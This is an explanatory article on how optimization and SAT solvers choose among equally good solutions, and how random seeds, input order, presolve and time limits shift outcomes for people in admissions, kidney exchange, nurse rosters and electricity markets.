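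Solvers also use shortcuts that favour some solutions more strongly. Under the pure-literal rule, if a variable appears in the formula only in its positive form, the solver sets it to true without considering the alternative, because doing so can never violate a clause. Both variables in "*x*₁ or *x*₂" appear only in positive form. A solver that applies the rule to *x*₁ can never return "only *x*₂". If it applies the rule to both variables together, it always returns "both true", the solution that the random search finds least often. Ermon and colleagues name this rule as one reason why SAT solvers explore the possibilities so unevenly.

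### Local search

A local-search solver first gives every variable a value, usually at random, then changes the values one at a time until all the constraints hold. Unlike a backtracking search, it has no variable order, and it starts from different values each time, so it might seem less likely to favour particular solutions.

Mann and Hartmann (2010), in *Numerical Solution-Space Analysis of Satisfiability Problems*, tested whether a program called ASAT finds every solution equally often. At each step, ASAT picks a variable from a violated clause. It flips the variable if this reduces the number of violated clauses, and otherwise flips it only with a fixed probability. They generated a random formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses, ran ASAT a million times from different random starting points, and counted how often it found each solution. Some solutions came up far more often than others.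 If all solutions were equally likely, the probability of a result this uneven would be below 10<sup>−323</sup>, the smallest number their software could represent.

With a million runs, even a slight bias would produce a tiny probability, so that figure does not measure the size of the effect. The solutions formed five clusters. Within a cluster, any solution can be reached from any other by changing one variable at a time without violating a clause. Most of ASAT's solutions came from the smallest cluster. When the researchers let each run move around its cluster before recording a solution, the counts became much more even within clusters but still differed between them. They found that the bias persisted regardless of problem size. These were random formulas, however, and the bias in a real scheduling problem, such as a roster, could be larger or smaller.

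Some methods, such as simulated annealing, give every solution the same chance of being found if they run for long enough. Ermon and colleagues note that the time simulated annealing needs for this often grows exponentially with the number of variables. Mann and Hartmann tried parallel tempering, which runs several copies of the search with different amounts of randomness and swaps them. It sampled solutions almost evenly on most of their formulas but was clearly biased on some, and the bias in the worst cases grew as the constraints got tighter.

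OR-Tools lists a local-search heuristic modelled on Feasibility Jump as enabled by default in CP-SAT. CP-SAT too may therefore find its first solution by repairing a guess rather than by going through the variables in order.

### Corners and centres

Some problems have variables that can take any value in a range. Suppose a ministry divides one million dollars among three districts, with no other conditions. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the shares, then

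*x* + *y* + *z* = 1, with *x*, *y*, *z* ≥ 0.

The feasible set is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear problems, checks only corners. It finds each one by setting as many variables as possible to their limits, here two of the three to zero, and calculating the rest from the equations. When there is an objective, the method moves from corner to neighbouring corner for as long as the objective improves. This works because, if a linear problem like this one has a best value, at least one corner attains it. Without an objective, the method stops at the first feasible corner, so one district gets the whole million and the other two get nothing, even though an equal division also satisfies the constraints.

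An interior-point method searches inside the triangle. With no objective, it converges to the analytic centre, the point that maximizes the product of the distances from all the limits. Here that means maximizing *xyz*, which gives each district a third. The CVX user's answer probably came from a method of this kind. Many solvers follow an interior-point method with a step called crossover, which moves the answer to a corner, so an analyst can't count on getting the centre.

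The centre also depends on how the analyst wrote the constraints, even though it looks fairer than a corner. If the condition *x* ≥ 0 appears twice by mistake, the feasible set stays the same, but the method maximizes *x*²*yz*. The first district's share then rises from a third to a half, unless the solver removes the duplicate before solving.

Viens and colleagues found a corner solution in a small model of a power grid. Two generators in a symmetrical network could supply electricity at the same cost, so any division of the load between them was equally good. Gurobi assigned all 100 units to the first generator. Viens and colleagues add that this plan would not be feasible in a more exact model of the grid, and that correcting it would require starting a generator that the plan had left off.

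Integer programming solvers share some of this behaviour. A solver typically starts with the relaxation, an easier version of the problem that drops the whole-number requirement. If some variables come out as fractions, it branches on one of them, as a backtracking search would. In the admissions example without scores, every corner of the relaxation is one of the five feasible pairs, so the simplex method finds a pair without any branching.

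Solvers also use rounding heuristics, which turn a fractional answer into a whole-number one to try to find a feasible solution early. The analytic centre of the admissions relaxation is *a* = *b* = 2/3 and *c* = *d* = 1/3. Rounding each value to the nearest whole number gives AB. A solver that started from this point and stopped at its first feasible solution would return AB regardless of the order of the four names in the file. Four of the five feasible pairs include C or D, but neither would ever be admitted.

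### Solutions that disappear before the search starts

Before searching, most solvers simplify the problem in a step called presolve. Some simplifications preserve every solution, but others discard some. FICO's *Presolve considerations*, part of the manual for the commercial solver Xpress, explains that the default settings are meant for users who need only one best solution. These settings remove solutions that are symmetric to another, as well as solutions that the software can prove are worse than some that remain. Users who want to see the discarded solutions must turn these settings off, and the search may then take much longer. OR-Tools has a similar setting for CP-SAT.

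In the admissions example without scores, A and B are interchangeable under the constraints, and so are C and D. A common way to exploit such symmetry is to add the conditions *a* ≥ *b* and *c* ≥ *d*, so that B gets in only if A does and D only if C does. These conditions don't change whether a feasible pair exists, but they remove AD, BC and BD, leaving only AB and AC. A is now certain of a place and D has no chance, as happened when the office had scores and D's was the lowest. This time D is excluded only because D is listed last in the file. Changing the random seed wouldn't help, since no feasible pair in the reduced problem includes D.

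Demeulemeester and colleagues warn that if a model contains symmetry-breaking constraints, or rules that keep only some of the optimal solutions, a lottery over the remaining solutions may give people the wrong chances. Rules that discard only non-optimal solutions don't cause this problem. An office that plans to draw lots between tied outcomes therefore needs to check the model first, because an analyst may, years earlier, have added a condition such as *c* ≥ *d* to make the program run faster.

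### Parallel threads and the wording of the model

Many solvers run several searches at once on different processor cores. In a portfolio solver, each thread works on the whole problem with different settings, and the threads share the clauses they learn. The solver stops when one thread finds a solution. Timing affects which thread finishes first and which clauses it has received by then, and timing varies with whatever else the computer is doing.

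In *Deterministic Parallel DPLL (DP 2LL)*, Hamadi, Jabbour and colleagues (2011) measured how much this matters by running the parallel solver ManySAT ten times on each of 23 solvable problems from a 2010 competition, without changing anything between runs. On 16 of the problems, every successful run returned a different solution. On five, every successful run returned the same one, perhaps because there was no other. On eight problems about cryptographic functions, two runs typically assigned different values to about a third of the variables. On a few other problems, the values differed for 2% of the variables or less.

 

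CP-SAT also runs a portfolio of search strategies. By default, it uses every core on the machine and leaves off the mode that would make a parallel search repeatable. According to OR-Tools, the solver runs only as many strategies from the top of its list as it has room for. The same roster program may therefore use different strategies on an office laptop and a large server, and return different rosters.

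CP-SAT has so many parts that even a user who knows the main settings may not be able to predict which solution it returns. In Google's exercise with *x*, *y* and *z*, a search that took the variables in order and tried the lowest value first would return *x* = 0, *y* = 1, *z* = 0, but Google's program returns *x* = 1, *y* = 0, *z* = 0. The difference might come from presolve, another strategy, or the way CP-SAT turns whole numbers into true-or-false variables.

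Rewriting a model without changing its meaning can also change the result. *HordeSat* (2015), which describes a large parallel SAT solver, suggests giving copies of the same deterministic solver the clauses in different orders so that they search differently. An analyst who moves a rule about night shifts from the top of a file to the bottom may change the search by accident.

Users can steer the search more directly with a hint, a suggested value for each variable that the solver tries first. A hospital might supply last week's roster as a hint, because most of it will still work and the solver will finish sooner. If the whole roster still satisfies every constraint, the solver will probably return it unchanged, and the same people will work on Sunday again.

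According to OR-Tools, the CP-SAT solver shuffles variables and constraints during software tests, unless a programmer turns this off, so that code doesn't come to rely on one particular solution when several are equally good. Outside tests, the shuffling is off and the random seed is 1 at the start of every run. Changing the seed can also change the search path, an effect researchers have measured for integer programs.

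## How much seeds and variable order change the result

If the admissions office reruns its solver with a new random seed, the solver may take longer and may also admit different people. A change in the running time or search path is performance variability, while a change in who gets in is outcome variability. Researchers have measured performance variability for integer programs since at least 2008. Applicants care about who gets in, but most of the published measurements are of time.

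### One problem, very different running times

In a 2008 talk, Emilie Danna described how the same version of CPLEX solved 10teams, a sports-scheduling problem, on two different computers. *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming* (Lodi and Tramontani, 2013) reports that the solver finished after 2,731 steps of the simplex method, without branching, on a Linux machine. On a machine running AIX, another operating system, it took 122,948 steps and explored 1,426 nodes, the subproblems that a solver creates by branching. *When Solvers Get Moody* (Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026) gives the running times as 0.41 and 41.39 seconds, respectively.

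Koch, Achterberg and colleagues (2010), in *MIPLIB 2010*, measured the effect more systematically. They took 67 test problems that SCIP, a noncommercial solver, could solve in under four hours. For each problem they made 100 copies by shuffling the order of the variables and constraints, and they gave SCIP up to ten hours per copy. If *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ are the running times of the copies and *m* is their mean, the variability score is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

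VS = (1/*m*) · √( [(*t*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*t*ₙ − *m*)²] / *n* ).

If half the copies take one hour and half take three, the mean is two hours, the standard deviation is one hour, and the score is 0.5.

The scores ranged from 0.05 to 2.23, and no problem behaved the same way in all 100 copies. Depending on the problem, the slowest copy took between 1.29 and 915 times as long as the fastest. In the most extreme case, shuffling the file increased the solving time from a few seconds to nearly two hours. The 67 problems took 45.1 hours in total in their original order. Choosing the fastest copy of each problem would have reduced the total to 25.5 hours, and choosing the slowest would have increased it to about 172 hours.

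Koch and colleagues solved one problem on a 32-core machine with different numbers of threads. Adding a thread made the solver faster in 14 cases and slower in 17.

### Ties and starting points

Lodi and Tramontani trace much of this variability to how solvers break ties. A solver scores the candidate variables and branches on the one with the highest score. No score can separate all the candidates, and a common tiebreaker is to take whichever comes first in the file. If the file lists the variables in another order, the solver branches on a different one. It then works on different subproblems, finds different solutions and discards different parts of the tree. Rounding can have the same effect, because two scores that should be equal may differ in the last digit on one computer and not on another.

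The order of the file may only reflect how somebody supplied the data. Pedranzini (2025) makes this point about industrial clients in *Automatic Matrix Decomposition for Reducing Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers*, and tries to rearrange equivalent versions of a problem into one common form before solving them.

Ties are especially likely in problems about people. For example, two nurses with the same contract and qualifications have identical numbers in the model. Adegbindin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict which problems would be erratic, and found that repeated numbers in the objective were associated with higher predicted variability. They think the repetition creates more ties. If so, an employer that treats its staff equally in the model will tend to leave more decisions to the tiebreaker.

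Lodi and Tramontani also describe an experiment by Matteo Fischetti and Michele Monaci, who selected 38 problems that were difficult for CPLEX. They gave each problem an extra constraint that rules nothing out, requiring a sum of nonnegative variables to be at least −1. They made nine versions, each listing the variables in a different random order. On average, CPLEX was 8% to 25% faster on eight versions and 9% slower on the ninth.

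The useless constraint helped because it changed the order in which CPLEX loaded the variables, not because it made the problems any easier. Fischetti and Monaci had picked problems on which CPLEX was slow in the original order, so almost any other order was likely to be an improvement. A researcher who had added a new technique instead might have credited the technique with the gain. Fischetti and Monaci later used this variation in a method that starts several short runs and continues only the most promising one.

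Some ties arise before the solver branches. It first solves the relaxation, whose best answer can often be described in many equally good ways. The simplex method returns one of these descriptions, and the rest of the search starts from it. *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (2026) explains that these starting points all give the same bound but can leave different variables to branch on.

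Fischetti, Lodi and colleagues (2015), in *Improving branch-and-cut performance by random sampling*, first checked whether some solvers were unaffected by shuffling. They ran CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress on ten shuffled versions of each test problem. The three solvers were about equally variable overall, but their variability on individual problems often differed. On one problem, the variability scores were 0.35 for CPLEX, 0.51 for Gurobi and 2.89 for Xpress, out of a maximum of about 3.2 for ten runs.

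They then tried to make CPLEX's performance less variable. Their method runs the first stage of the search ten times with different seeds, pools the results, and continues from there. The rest of the search needed about 15% less computing effort and about 25% fewer nodes. But on the problems that CPLEX could solve both with and without the method, the effort varied as much from seed to seed as before. IBM built a version with two runs into CPLEX to make the solver faster. Lodi and Tramontani doubt that removing the variability is practical for any general-purpose solver if it makes the solver slower overall.

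### Measurements from 2026

Adegbindin and colleagues have since run SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 problems from a newer edition of the MIPLIB library, with a limit of four hours per run. They changed the random seed each time and shuffled the variables and constraints. They also ran Gurobi on 388 of the problems, changing only the seed. On many problems, all 100 runs behaved much alike. A minority of problems varied enormously, including some that were small and usually quick to solve. On one problem, most SCIP runs finished in well under a minute, but 11 had not finished after four hours.

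A problem that was erratic with SCIP was only somewhat more likely to be erratic with Gurobi. The correlation between the two solvers' rankings of the problems by how erratic they were was 0.40, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. One problem in the library had no known optimal solution when the experiment began. Two of the 100 SCIP runs solved it, one in about two minutes and the other in nearly three hours.

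*To Race or Not to Race?* (Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender, 2026) used 101,615 runs of this kind to estimate how much extra seeds help. On 113 of the problems, some seeds led to a proof of optimality within four hours and others did not. On these problems, a single seed succeeded 47% of the time, and at least one of four seeds succeeded 71% of the time. Across all the problems, the success rate rose only from 43% to 46%, because on most of them either every seed succeeded or none did.

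Running several seeds at once and stopping when the first one finishes can save computing time. Suppose four runs in five take one minute and the fifth takes 100. A single run then takes 20.8 minutes on average. Two runs side by side finish after 4.96 minutes on average, because both are slow only one time in 25, so together they use 9.92 minutes of computing time. The paper shows that two runs use less computing time on average than one whenever the Gini coefficient of the running times, a measure of inequality, is above one half. In this example it is 0.76. A hospital that runs several seeds this way adopts the roster from whichever seed happens to finish first.

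The total can stay stable across seeds while individual results change. In *Mixed-integer programming formulations for the quadratic bin packing problem* (2026), Gurobi solved between 385 and 390 test problems with each of five seeds. But it solved 376 problems with all five seeds and 400 with at least one, so success depended on the seed for 24 problems. Similarly, a scheduling solver could fill the same 40 shifts with every seed but assign different nurses to them.

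### Scrambled formulas

SAT researchers have studied the same question by scrambling formulas, that is, rewriting them in an equivalent form, for instance with the variables reordered. In *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, Biere and Heule explain that the original order often reflects the structure of the underlying problem and so leads solvers to good first decisions. In their experiments, scrambling substantially affected the performance of individual solvers but, to their surprise, hardly changed the solvers' ranking.

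*Revisiting Restarts of CDCL* (2024) describes an experiment that ran the winner of a 2021 solver competition's main track 100 times on each problem, starting from a different random variable order each time. On a third of the satisfiable problems, the best of the 100 orders made the solver at least 32 times as fast as usual. The random orders also let it solve 33 satisfiable problems that it could not solve with its usual order.

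Software verification tools, which rely on an extension of SAT solving called SMT, have a milder form of the problem. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) shuffled the statements in each query and found that usually only a small share of queries became unstable, though in some categories more than 10% did.

A SAT solver stops as soon as it finds a solution, so on satisfiable problems these experiments test the first-feasible rule. They record how long the solver took to find a solution, but not which one it found.

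That omission is reasonable for benchmarking. Koch and colleagues point out that a different path through the tree often leads to a different whole-number solution, because most models have several optimal ones. They advise researchers to check that each new solution satisfies the constraints and has the expected objective value. In the admissions example with scores, AB and AC would both pass that check, although B gets a place in one and C in the other.

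### Kidney exchange

Some of the best evidence about outcomes comes from kidney exchange. In *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs*, Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues (2021) counted how many plans achieve the maximum number of transplants. They used simulated pools based on US data and a second set based on Canadian data, with 50 pools of each size. A plan could include swaps among two or three patient-donor pairs. They first calculated the maximum number of transplants, then made that number a constraint and used a program to search for every plan that satisfied it.

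In the US pools with 70 pairs, the program found an average of 788,673 optimal plans. Many of these give kidneys to the same patients through different swaps. If each set of patients counts only once, the average falls to 10,953. In the Canadian pools of the same size, the averages were 616,120 plans and 2,750 sets of patients.

Demeulemeester and colleagues later used the US pools to count the patients whose transplant depends on which optimal plan the exchange adopts. The table gives the averages from both studies.

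| Pairs in pool | Optimal plans | Distinct sets of patients | Patients in some optimal plans but not all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 256 | 31 | 5.5 |
| 30 | 8,524 | 86 | 9.3 |
| 40 | 220,181 | 2,522 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 352,953 | 6,570 | 17.4 |
| 60 | 594,217 | 7,001 | 27.5 |
| 70 | 788,673 | 10,953 | 29.5 |

The average numbers of optimal plans reported for the larger pools are probably too low. Farnadi and colleagues stopped the program after 30 minutes, when it had not finished for about half of these pools. They do not say whether the averages leave out the unfinished pools or include the plans found before time ran out. If they leave them out, the averages describe the pools that were easiest to search, which probably have fewer optimal plans. If they include partial counts, those counts are too low.

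The time limit probably also distorted another set of averages in the same study. Some exchanges use further criteria, such as the number of separate swaps, to choose between plans with equally many transplants. With such criteria, the average number of optimal plans in the US pools rises to 142,137 at 50 pairs and then falls to 42,478 at 70, though one would expect larger pools to have more. These averages still suggest that the extra criteria leave thousands of plans tied.

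The last column of the table can be filled in without listing every plan. A patient belongs in it if the solver can find one optimal plan that includes the patient and another that leaves the patient out. Checking every patient in a pool of 70 pairs this way took about one second on a laptop processor. On average, 29.5 of the 70 patients received a kidney under some optimal plans but not others.

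Farnadi and colleagues then examined the usual practice, the first-best rule. If the solver always returns the same plan for a given pool, each patient's chance of being included is either 0 or 1. The lowest chance among patients who appear in at least one optimal plan is then 1 if the returned plan includes all of them and 0 otherwise. In small pools the plan sometimes includes them all, so the average of this lowest chance over many pools was above zero. In large pools the average approached zero, because almost every plan leaves out someone whom another optimal plan would have included.

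They also changed the solver's random seed and got the same solutions. The paper reports this in one sentence and does not give the number of seeds. These pools are easy for a modern solver, which may explain the difference from the benchmark studies. In later experiments by Demeulemeester and colleagues, Gurobi needed about 0.03 seconds to find an optimal plan for 70 pairs. A search that short may involve few decisions that a seed could affect.

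Gurobi and CPLEX were just as consistent in the school example, leaving out the twins in every input order. A lottery over the four optimal outcomes could have given each of the five applicants a 60% chance of a place.

### Shuffling the variables on purpose

An exchange might try to fix this problem by adding its own randomness. Demeulemeester and colleagues tested two simple ways to do so, using Gurobi 10.0 and the US kidney pools. One was to shuffle the order of the patients' variables before each run. The other was to perturb the objective by adding a small random amount to each patient's value, so that some patients counted slightly more than others.

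They limited each method to 1,000 runs per pool and calculated how often the solver selected each patient. They compared these rates with the highest minimum chance that a lottery over the optimal plans could guarantee every patient whose result depended on the choice of plan. In almost all the pools with 70 pairs, both methods left at least one of these patients with less than 5% of that minimum. For example, if a lottery could have given each of them at least a 40% chance, shuffling or perturbing left one with a chance below 2%, or fewer than 20 selections in 1,000 runs.

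A patient's chance of being included may be close to zero because the solver returns the same plan almost every time, or because it returns many different plans that all leave that patient out. The results do not show which is the case, and the patient is equally badly off in both.

Perturbing the objective can still leave some patients with little chance of being selected, even though it gives every patient the same chance of a bonus. The solver picks the plan with the highest total, so a patient whom the exchange can include only through one unusual combination of swaps is rarely selected, because everyone else in that combination needs high values too. Even a lottery that gave every optimal plan the same probability had this weakness, and left at least one patient below the 5% level in 30 of the 50 largest pools.

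Shuffling did much better in a scheduling problem, where 10 to 25 jobs had to be ordered on one machine to minimize their total delay past their due dates. Each job represented a person who wanted it done on time. Demeulemeester and colleagues measured where each person's average result fell between the worst and best results that person could get from any optimal schedule. By this measure, shuffling improved as the number of people affected grew. In the largest cases, the worst-off person did about as well under shuffling as under most of the purpose-built lotteries.

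They suggest the difference lies in what people can receive. A patient either gets a kidney or doesn't, but a job can be one day late instead of five, so a schedule can give many people a middling result. They add that further research is needed to show whether this holds for other problems. An organization therefore can't assume shuffling will work for it because it worked elsewhere.

### What happens when the solver stops early

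Both kidney studies let the solver reach an optimal plan, so they tested the first-best rule, not the first-feasible rule. Their counts still apply to a first-feasible procedure if a constraint fixes the number of transplants at the maximum, as in the search by Farnadi and colleagues. Their results about individual patients' chances may not apply, because a solver without an objective can use different heuristics.

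Without that constraint, the search determines much more of a first-feasible rule's result. Farnadi and colleagues report that accepting plans with slightly fewer transplants raised the number of possible plans from 164 to 213,250 in a pool of size 40. In pools of size 70, giving up a single transplant let 98 to 99% of patients appear in at least one acceptable plan, so the constraints alone exclude almost nobody.

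*CPLEX Performance Variability* (2015), a blog post, describes a small experiment that comes closer to early stopping. The author ran CPLEX on a cost-minimization problem 85 times, with a different seed each time, and stopped every run after 60 seconds. One run ended with a solution that cost 11, which the author believes is the minimum. Three ended at 12, and the other 81 ended at 144. Someone who tried a single seed would have had about a one in 21 chance of a good solution, and would probably have concluded the problem was hard.

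The solver always began by finding the same trivial solution, which cost 216, about twenty times the lowest cost found. An organization that used the first-feasible rule would therefore have received that solution with any seed. With a one-minute limit on the same problem, the result depended on the seed.

The clearest direct evidence of which solution a solver finds first comes from SAT experiments with ManySAT and ASAT. ManySAT often returned a different solution on every run, and ASAT favoured some solutions over others. The variables in those formulas did not stand for people, so the experiments cannot show how unevenly a first-feasible roster would treat its nurses.

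### Erratic, rigid and fair

Solutions from the same type of solver can thus vary widely or hardly at all between runs, and running time is a poor predictor of which will happen. A solver may take a minute with one seed and four hours with another, yet return the same solution. It may also take equally long with both seeds but return a solution that favours someone else.

Neither behaviour is a fair draw, which gives each person the chance that somebody has decided they should have. A rigid solver gives some people no chance, as it did the twins. An erratic solver may give everyone some chance, but that chance depends on ties, rounding and the shape of the search tree, and nobody has chosen it or knows what it is.

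Most people affected by a solver's decision don't benefit from the variation in its results. Researchers see this variation because they change the seed or shuffle the file hundreds of times, but an office normally runs its solver once, with the default seed and the file in its usual order. If that combination puts C at a disadvantage, it doesn't help C that another seed would have produced a different result.

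An organization can measure how much input order affects its own decisions. Suppose any of five nurses could work the Sunday shift. The hospital could shuffle the staff file 1,000 times, stop the solver at its first feasible roster each time, and count how often each nurse gets the shift. With equal chances, each nurse would get it about 200 times, and about 95% of the time a given nurse's count would fall between 175 and 225. If one nurse gets the shift 600 times and another never does, shuffling the file does not give them equal chances. If all five counts are close to 200, the hospital could use shuffling as a rough lottery, but it would have to shuffle again before every real roster.

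## Who gains and loses from near-identical electricity schedules

The kidney studies counted the patients a tie affects, but nobody can put a number on how much each patient gains or loses. In electricity markets, researchers can calculate every power plant's profit under each schedule a solver might return. Some plants' yearly profits differ by millions of dollars between schedules that cost almost the same to run.

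### How a grid operator picks tomorrow's power plants

Unit commitment is the problem of deciding which power plants will run in each hour of the next day, and how much each will produce, to meet demand at the lowest total cost. It needs yes-or-no variables because a plant may be expensive to start, have a minimum output once it is on, and have to stay on for several hours. *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2018) modelled 1,011 plants in PJM, a large market in the eastern United States, and needed 72,792 yes-or-no variables for a single day.

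In the main US markets, plant owners submit offers stating their costs and technical limits, and an independent grid operator runs a solver on all the offers together. The operator must publish a schedule within a few hours, so it stops the solver at a time limit or once the optimality gap is small enough. MISO, the Midwestern operator, used a 0.1% tolerance in 2018. Time limits still matter with current software. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026) reports tests in which a solver with 100 seconds per case and a 0.1% tolerance finished 77 of 100 cases. The remaining schedules had gaps of up to 0.46%.

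After setting the schedule, the operator calculates a price for each hour. The usual price is the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour (MWh) with the plants that are on, and every plant that runs receives it. A different schedule can therefore change an owner's profit by turning the owner's plant on or off, or by turning other plants on or off and so changing the price. Sioshansi and Tignor (2012), in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?*, point out that when a single utility owned all the plants, a slightly worse schedule only raised its costs a little. With separate owners, such a schedule also moves money between them.

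### Schedules that cost the same and pay differently

In *Equity and Efficiency of Unit Commitment in Competitive Electricity Markets* (1997), Johnson, Oren and Svoboda found that schedules with almost the same total cost gave individual plants very different profits. They scheduled 17 stylized plants over a week, using demand data from the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric. Solvers at the time typically left optimality gaps of 1% to 2%, so it was reasonable to hope that better solvers would remove the problem.

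Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, tested that hope on one day's offers from 276 plants in New England. They first used the older method to produce eleven schedules, all within 1.82% of the lowest possible cost. Compared with the optimal schedule, each one changed the profits of 109 to 141 plants. All eleven raised the price in one evening hour by more than $45. In most of these schedules, one plant ran at the same times as in the optimal one but made a profit instead of a loss, because it produced much of its electricity in that hour.

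They then gave the same problem to CPLEX, which found five schedules on its way to the optimal one. The first cost $398 more than the optimum of about $8.07 million, a difference of 0.005%. But its price for the eleventh hour of the day was $114.95 per MWh, nearly twice the $59.72 in the optimal schedule. An operator using the first-feasible rule would have adopted the first schedule.

Two of the 276 plants stated the same costs and limits in their offers. They ran identically in the optimal schedule, but in each of the five earlier schedules one ran at a loss of $90.70 per MWh and the other stayed off. The averages that Sioshansi and colleagues report imply that one plant took the loss four times and the other once, and nothing in the offers explains the difference. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) notes that identical plants tend to share a site and an owner or operator,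 so such a choice often only shifts money between plants with the same owner.

A fuller model of the same market included the transmission network and buyers who respond to prices. CPLEX maximized total surplus, which is what the electricity is worth to buyers minus what it costs to produce. It found 38 schedules before the optimal one. The table compares plants' profits under seven of them with their profits under the optimal schedule.

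| Schedule, in order found | Shortfall from the best total surplus | Average change in profit per MWh | Largest change in profit per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20% | $0.44 | $3.07 |
| 6 | 0.33% | $0.76 | $3.01 |
| 17 | 0.13% | $0.04 | $0.32 |
| 20 | 0.062% | $0.20 | $5.61 |
| 30 | 0.0028% | $0.01 | $0.79 |
| 34 | 0.0010% | $0.26 | $1.08 |
| 38 | 0.0000008% | $0.01 | $0.07 |

Profits did not consistently move closer to their optimal values as schedules improved. Schedule 34 fell only $111 short of the best total surplus of $10.9 million, but changed profits on average more than six times as much as schedule 17, which fell $13,987 short. A tighter tolerance saves money overall but does not reliably protect individual owners.

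Sioshansi and Tignor simulated a year of the New England market with tolerances of 1%, 0.01%, 0.0001% and zero, and found that a plant's gains and losses on different days did not cancel out. One plant earned $8.1 million with optimal schedules, $13.9 million with the 0.01% tolerance and $7.3 million with the 1% tolerance. Another earned $234,000 less on a single day under the 0.01% tolerance than under the optimal schedule, although it produced almost the same amount of electricity. In one hour of that day, its price was $60 per MWh instead of $502.

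Differences build up partly because stopping and restarting a plant costs money, so a plant that runs today is more likely to run tomorrow. Flexible plants that run mainly at peak demand were especially exposed to these differences, because a few hours can make up much of their year. The simulation reused one day's offers for the whole year, so its figures illustrate the effect and don't show what real owners earned.

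Eldridge and colleagues suggest that an owner who learned that a cheaper schedule would also have paid them more might have a legal complaint that the operator's schedule was "arbitrary and capricious". As of 2018, nobody had made that argument in legal proceedings. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the claim was weak or because owners didn't know what they would have earned under the optimal schedule.

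### Make-whole payments and misreported costs

Most operators already compensate owners for some of these effects. If a plant's revenue for the day does not cover the costs in its offer, the operator adds a make-whole payment:

payment = max(0, stated costs − revenue).

An owner who states costs of $10,000 and receives $7,000 from sales gets another $3,000. With this rule, the two identical New England plants both break even, so it no longer matters which one has to run.

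In the simpler New England model, make-whole payments seem to remove almost all the differences. Sioshansi and colleagues report that, after these payments, the first of the five schedules changed no plant's profit by more than two cents per MWh, and the other four changed none. Either the two-cent figure or the doubled price in the first schedule may be a mistake, because the doubled price alone should add about $2.30 per MWh to the revenue of a plant that runs steadily all day. The fuller model is probably a better guide. Its prices differed from the optimal ones by up to about 10%, and the profit changes in the table remain even after make-whole payments.

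The differences in profit remain because a make-whole payment covers a loss but not a missed profit. If the solver leaves out a plant that would have earned $5,000, its owner receives nothing. The year-long simulation included make-whole payments, and the plant with the $8.1 million baseline still gained or lost depending on the tolerance.

Owners may also change their offers if they know that small details can affect the schedule. Johnson, Oren and Svoboda warned that owners could profit by misstating their costs or technical limits. Make-whole payments give owners another reason to misstate costs, because the payments depend on the costs they state. *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2020) mentions JP Morgan, whose conduct in California's market led to a $410 million settlement.

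They also give an example in which a tie alone creates an incentive to distort offers. A market needs very slightly more than 225 MWh in one hour and has fifteen plants:

- five cheap plants, each producing up to 25 MWh at $10 per MWh;
- five all-or-nothing plants, each producing either nothing or exactly 25 MWh at $15 per MWh;
- five expensive plants, each producing up to 25 MWh at $25 per MWh.

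The cheapest schedule uses all five cheap plants, four of the five all-or-nothing plants, and a tiny amount from an expensive one. Any four of the all-or-nothing plants give the same total cost, so five schedules tie. One more MWh would have to come from an expensive plant, which makes the price $25. Each of the four chosen plants earns (25 − 15) × 25 = $250, and the fifth earns nothing.

If the solver is equally likely to leave out any of the five, each owner can expect $200. An owner can do better by offering the plant's output at zero cost, a practice called self-commitment, because the solver will then always choose that plant. The owner gets $250 as long as at least one other owner does not self-commit. But if all five do, they displace cheaper production, the price falls to $10, and each loses $125.

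Eldridge and colleagues (2018) calculate an equilibrium in which each owner self-commits with a probability of 0.83 and expects to earn only about $72. All five self-commit about 40% of the time, and when they do, the cost of meeting demand rises from $2,750 to $2,875. The expected cost therefore rises by about 1.8%, although the paper reports 1.4%. Self-scheduled plants made up about 41% of actual offers in PJM, but their owners can have other reasons for self-scheduling, such as poor modeling of their plants in the operator's software.

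### A price that does not depend on the schedule

Sioshansi and colleagues expected the problem to persist in any market that schedules plants centrally and can't find the exact optimum. Eldridge and colleagues reply that it depends on how the operator sets prices. Under one of the rules they test, the operator keeps the solver's schedule but calculates prices from a relaxed problem in which a plant can be partly on. This approximates convex hull pricing. They do not propose adopting the rule, and they leave open whether a new pricing policy would make markets more efficient.

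In the example's relaxed problem, one more MWh would come from turning on a small part of the fifth all-or-nothing plant, so the price is $15. All five plants now earn (15 − 15) × 25 = $0, whether they run or not. No owner gains from being among the four that run, so none has a reason to self-commit. The expensive plant supplies only the last tiny amount, so it needs only a tiny make-whole payment.

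The relaxed problem uses the offers and the demand but not the chosen schedule. Every near-optimal schedule therefore has the same prices, and an owner's profit can change only if the plant's own output or make-whole payment changes. Eldridge and colleagues also prove a limit on how much money a suboptimal schedule can move. Let *R* be the sum of the absolute changes in every plant's profit and in consumers' surplus, compared with the optimal schedule. Then

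*R* ≤ 2(*z* − *z*\*) + 4(*z*\* − *L*),

where *z* is the cost of the chosen schedule, *z*\* is the lowest possible cost, and *L* is a lower bound on cost that the prices imply. The first bracket measures how much the schedule wastes, and the second measures how well the prices fit a problem in which plants are really either on or off. If both are small, no group of owners can gain or lose much. They found no comparable limit for the usual pricing rule that an operator could calculate without first finding the optimal schedule.

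In their tests on a standard 96-plant system, a near-optimal schedule moved an average of 10.1% of total cost under the usual rule and 0.12% under the relaxed one. On cases based on PJM, the averages were 0.80% and 0.01%. The amount also depends on how the rule is relaxed. A looser version moved 2.28% on the 96-plant system. Another version, which allows only the plants in the chosen schedule to be partly on, moved 25.1%, because its prices still depend on the schedule.

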